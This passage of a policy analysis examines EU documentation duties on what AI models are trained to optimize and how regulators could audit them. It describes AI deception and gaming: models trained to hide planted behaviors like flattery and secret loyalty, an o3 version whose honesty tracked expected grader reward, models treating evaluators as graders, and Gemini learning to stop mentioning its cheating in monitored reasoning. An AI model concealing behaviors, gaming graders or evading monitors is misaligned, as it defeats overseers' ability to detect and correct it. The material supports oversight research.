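Article 17 regulates features that serve an engagement objective. Neither Domínguez de Olazábal nor Beijing Business Today lists feed ranking as one of these features. The opt-out from algorithmic recommendations that the Commission considered in 2025 would have come closer to covering it. A person could turn off autoplay, streaks and unrelated notifications and still see videos that TikTok or YouTube had ranked by predicted viewing time. Either company could also keep launching whichever version of its feed kept people watching longest. With fewer other features to rely on, it would have more reason to improve the ranking.

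In its preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, the Commission instead suggested changes to the recommender systems themselves. Those cases concern only the very largest platforms. For a smaller video app or a chatbot company, the DFA might be the main EU law on compulsive use among adults, and its specific rule requires only a switch.

The DFA's broader provisions could go further. Article 10 covers how a company designs, organizes or operates its interface. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including apps. If the DFA uses the same definition, an authority could argue that ranking is part of operating the interface. An authority could also use the general rule on unfair practices, since Article 3(3) protects the decision to continue. A company that saw in tests that a version made people stay longer than they intended, and then launched it, would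 have a hard time showing professional diligence. Both arguments depend on how courts rule and on an authority obtaining the test records.

The KIDS Act comes closer to regulating what chatbots are trained to optimize, though indirectly. A provider could still reward return visits in training. But if that reward made the chatbot likely to create dependence, changing a few phrases would not be enough to comply, and the provider might have to reduce or remove the reward. A 19-year-old using the same model would have to find the off switch, because the provider would have no such obligation for a user of that age.

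## Checking what a model was trained to optimize

The proposed KIDS Act might require a chatbot company to drop a training reward that makes children dependent, but an authority would first have to learn that the reward exists. Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, must already document "what the model is designed to optimise for". Such a record is of little use unless someone can check it, and researchers have started to measure how well auditors can do that.

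### What the record must contain

The phrase appears in point 2(b) of the annex, alongside training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them. Providers must give this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a brief entry may be enough for a small model. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models with a large impact on the EU market, must also describe their evaluations and any fine-tuning. Developers usually introduce people's preferences and ratings during fine-tuning, so this description could be more informative than the entry under point 2(b).

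The annex does not fix how exact the entry on optimization must be. All three entries below could be true of the same invented assistant:

| Entry in the record | What an inspector learns |
|---|---|
| "Helpful and accurate answers" | The developer's stated aim |
| "A preference score, correctness checks and users' thumbs ratings" | The reward signals |
| "The same signals, weighted 50, 30 and 20 percent; among finished candidates we release the one with the highest seven-day retention" | The weights and the release metric |

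The weights can determine whether training favors flattery, as in the earlier example of a weak business plan, but the second entry would be worded the same whatever the weights were.

Only the third entry mentions retention. A provider could argue that a release metric is not part of what a model "is designed to optimise for". That argument is weak when the company releases whichever of ten candidates has the highest retention, because picking the maximum is optimization. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The company may therefore not need to keep records of the nine candidates it rejected, and an inspector could not tell from the released model's record whether one of them was more accurate.

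A record about a model can also omit an objective used elsewhere in the product. Chai, for instance, used a separate reward model to select its chatbot's replies, and documentation of the chatbot alone would not have covered it.

Annex XI also requires only disclosure. A provider that listed "return visits within seven days" as its model's objective would comply, and an authority that objected to that objective would have to act under another law.

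### Who can see the record, and which models are exempt

Providers must give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that national authorities can also request it. The public has no right to request it. Companies that build products on a model receive different information, listed in the Commission's *Annex XII*, which doesn't include what the model is designed to optimize for. A start-up could build a homework tutor on another company's model without learning that the model had been rewarded for return visits.

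Many providers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help them comply. In its transparency chapter, signatories commit to drawing up the documentation and keeping it up to date, and the code provides a form covering the items in both annexes. A separate chapter on safety and security covers the extra items for models with systemic risk. An inspector interested in user feedback would want to see both sets of documents, since one states the objective and the other describes the fine-tuning.

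Article 53(2) of the Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source license with its weights, unless the model poses systemic risk. Weights here are the billions of numbers inside the model, not the weights in a reward formula. The exemption makes sense for details such as the model's architecture, which anyone can look up after downloading it, but less sense for the objective, because the model's weights don't record which rewards were used to train it.

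The documentation duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission could plausibly use Article 91 to ask for the reward settings behind a documentation entry, since it can't otherwise judge whether the entry is accurate. It is less clear whether "source code" in Article 92 includes the code that computes rewards, because the article is about access to the finished model.

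### Audits of models with planted behavior

If an inspector doubts a record that says a model was trained for accuracy, the inspector could examine the model for signs of another objective. To find out how often that works, researchers plant a behavior in a model and test whether an auditor who has not been told about it can identify it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes early work of this kind by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. In 2025, they trained a model on documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model came to behave accordingly. The documents a model is trained on can therefore change what it pursues, so a complete list of reward terms would not fully explain its behavior.

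A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It used 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, among them flattery, emotional bonding with the user, deference to users and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers made four versions of each behavior by planting it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then using one of two kinds of further training to stop the copy from disclosing the behavior.

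The auditor was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Ready-made test conversations from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
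| Forcing the start of the model's answer, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |

The three best tools take the model out of its usual role. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers questions may reveal it when it continues a page of plain text. These tools don't require access to the numbers inside the model, but a consumer chat app isn't enough, because it doesn't let people write the beginning of the assistant's answer. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best of the other tools.

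For engagement, the results on individual behaviors are more useful than the averages. The auditor reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through chat alone because the models showed both in ordinary answers. Deference to users was much harder to find. The auditor identified it in 17 of 64 audits by chat and in 41 of 64 with Petri's longer conversations. A quick inspection that would catch an assistant opening every answer with a compliment could miss one that gradually gives way when a user insists.

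The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of models trained on documents. It gave only modest gains on models trained on example conversations, and those gains mostly disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. Commercial assistants learn from conversations and ratings, so the lower figures probably better predict how a real inspection would go. But the auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would likely do better.

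A regulator would have to deal with false accusations, which the benchmark leaves out. The benchmark's auditor knew that every model had a hidden behavior, and it was not penalized for nine wrong guesses. Suppose 10 of 100 assistants have been trained to increase return visits, and an audit flags 58 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. It would flag about six of the 10 and nine of the other 90, so roughly three in five accusations would be false. Such an audit is good enough for deciding whose training records to request, but much too weak to support a fine.

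Auditors can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two ways to do this. One subtracts the old model's numbers from the new model's and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference, which holds much of the change in behavior. The other needs no access to those numbers and generates text that exaggerates the differences between the two models' word choices. An inspector could use either method to learn what changed when a company added user ratings to its training, as OpenAI did in April 2025, if the company kept the earlier version.

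### Models that do what they think the grader rewards

Training can also teach a model to aim for a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that shares its developer's aims whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

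The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between them:

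$$\text{gap} = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards completion}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

A model that follows its developer would produce a negative gap, because it would break the promise more often when it thought the leadership wanted the task finished. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run.

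| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted would score well. In 14 programming tests of neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also tended to choose the grader's preferred option more often as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

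The researchers had to give each copy two opposed preferences. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. For instance, a model told that EU law requires a certain coding style concluded that OpenAI's leadership must approve of it. To check the final method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

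The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these percentages don't describe the o3 that people used. Most of the tests involved programming, where automated graders are common, and the researchers caution that a model may take its grader into account there but not in ordinary chat. The result still matters for Annex XI, because a developer could record in good faith that it had designed a model to be honest and complete tasks, while the model had learned to do whichever it expected to score better.

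A regulator could adapt the method to engagement. One copy of an assistant would read that its grader rewards long conversations and users prefer short ones, and the other copy would read the reverse. If the first copy kept people talking after they said goodbye and the second let them leave, the assistant would be following the grader's preferences rather than the users'. A gap of zero between the copies would not rule out that the assistant had learned to prolong conversations. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can consistently do what earns reward without any concept of a grader. The model in the Williams experiment that singled out gullible users could have learned to do so purely by habit, and such a habit might not change when the model reads about graders.

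Reward-seeking also makes ordinary behavior tests less reliable, because a reward-seeking model treats its evaluator as another grader to please. In one transcript that the researchers selected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and submitted the code the user wanted. An assistant that recognized an inspector's questions as a test could let the inspector end the conversation at once, while still delaying other users who try to leave.

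### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google disclosed a case in which its own description of a model's training would have been wrong. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

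Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

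A rough calculation shows how badly this could mislead a developer. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of cheating at the start, and the model mentions 888 of them and leaves out 112. If cheating grew in line with the telltale features, there would be 1,260 cases at the end, with about 801 mentioned and 459 left out. A developer who counted only the mentioned cases would see a fall from 888 to 801 and conclude that cheating had declined by a tenth, when it had grown by a quarter.

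Google did a comparable training run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. That comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning its cheating in the other run. The run was small and wasn't used in any product, so it is more a warning about the method than about Gemini.

If Google had filled in an Annex XI record for this run, it would presumably have written that it penalized shortcuts. The entry would have described the design sincerely and accurately but omitted the pressure on the model to keep quiet. An inspector could have found the mistake only by checking which text the software passed to the grader.

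The same kind of mistake could put engagement into a reward without anyone intending it. Suppose a company rewards an assistant when another model judges that the user got what they came for. Engineers give the judging model the user's whole history to help it judge, including whether the user came back the next day. If the judging model gives higher scores when users return, the assistant is being trained to get return visits. The company's record would still list the reward as "task success", and everyone who signed it would believe that was accurate.

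### What each kind of evidence can prove

No single kind of evidence is enough to show whether a company optimized an assistant for engagement. The table lists what an inspector might prove with each kind.

| Evidence | What it could prove | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | That managers set a target, such as more daily users | Vague wording, or a design that the training did not follow |
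| Reward code and training logs | That longer or more frequent use raised the reward, and by how much | A score with a neutral name may draw on engagement data |
| Launch test results | That the company released the version with higher retention | Better answers raise retention too |
| The model's weights | How a new version differs from the last | They reflect what training produced, and several rewards could have produced it |
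| Behavior tests | That the assistant flatters people or delays goodbyes | The model may recognize the test, or behave badly only with certain users |
| Whistleblowers | What managers knew, and which fixes they refused | One person's view, and a selection of papers |

Reward code and logs are the most direct evidence of what a model was trained to optimize, and launch results are the most direct evidence of how the company chose which versions to release. Launch results can show that a company chose releases by retention, but only if the inspector separates retention from quality.

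Suppose a company chose between two finalist models for each of 12 releases, and 11 times it chose the one with higher retention. If the choices had nothing to do with retention, 11 or more such choices would occur by chance about once in 300 cases. The company can reply that the better assistant usually has higher retention too, and that it chose for quality. So the inspector should look at the releases where the two measures disagreed. If there were five, and the company chose the model with higher retention but lower accuracy every time, its explanation fails. Five releases is a small sample, but the inspector would also have the written reasons for each decision.

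Behavior tests show harm that the documents don't mention, though they can't establish a motive. They are also the only evidence in the table that an outsider can produce without the company's help, so it might be sensible for an inquiry to begin with them and use the results to justify a request for records. A law based on effects, such as the EU's proposed duty on chatbots and children's emotional dependence, might need little beyond behavior tests and a study of users. China's ban on dependence as a "service goal" can hardly be enforced without internal documents.

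Whistleblowers and lawsuits have so far revealed more about companies' real objectives than any disclosure requirement has. The 2021 leak exposed Facebook's point system, and court cases revealed Meta's targets for daily minutes. Both depend on luck and usually produce documents that are several years old. The email in which Zuckerberg set a target for time spent was more than ten years old by the time of the Los Angeles verdict.

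### Secrecy, cost and secure inspection

Companies have legitimate reasons to guard this material. Reward settings and launch results come from expensive experiments, and a rival that obtained them could avoid that expense. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the product itself. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, but a company may reasonably doubt that a public authority can protect files that foreign intelligence services want.

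An inspector needn't take the files away, however. A secure inspection could combine methods that already exist:

1. When training ends, the company computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of its reward code, settings, logs and launch results and sends only the fingerprint to the regulator. Nobody can work out the files from it, but changing a single character in them would produce a different fingerprint.
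2. If the regulator opens an inquiry, its staff read the files at the company's offices on a computer with no network connection, and check that the fingerprint still matches.
3. The regulator brings its own test questions. The company's servers run them on the current model and on the version before it, and only the scores leave the building.

The fingerprint prevents a company from rewriting its records after a scandal, but not from filing false ones at the start. To catch false records, inspectors could pick a short stretch of the training at random, have the company rerun it from a saved copy of the model, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Large computing systems don't repeat calculations exactly, so the two would differ slightly even if the company were honest, and inspectors would need to know how much variation is normal. This check would have helped in Google's case,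 because rerunning the code would have applied the penalty to the reasoning again, whatever was written about it in the documents.

A company might also give inspectors a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Inspectors could send the same few hundred questions to the public product from ordinary accounts and see whether the answers follow the same pattern.

Testing a finished model is cheap. In the AuditBench experiment, the auditor could write up to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per audit. Sixteen audits with each of 13 sets of tools come to at most 5.2 million tokens per model. At an assumed price of $50 per million, those tokens would cost $260, plus the expense of running the audited model. The method of Højmark and colleagues costs more because it requires retraining two copies, though on only about 20 million tokens each. The larger expense is skilled staff who can read reward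 code and notice that a "task success" score counts return visits.

The AuditBench results also weaken the case for demanding a model's weights first, since the best tools did not use them. A regulator could start with access that lets it write the beginning of the model's answer and have the model continue plain text. This would expose far less of the company's property than handing over the weights. The regulator could ask for the weights later if it needed to compare two versions of the model in detail.

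Even a two-day visit by inspectors would burden a small company, so it could instead file a short annual statement like the one suggested earlier for California's small operators, with fingerprints of the supporting files. The regulator would visit only if complaints or cheap behavior tests gave it a reason to, or if the company was selected at random. Without random selection, a company whose assistant behaved well in tests would risk little by filing a false statement.
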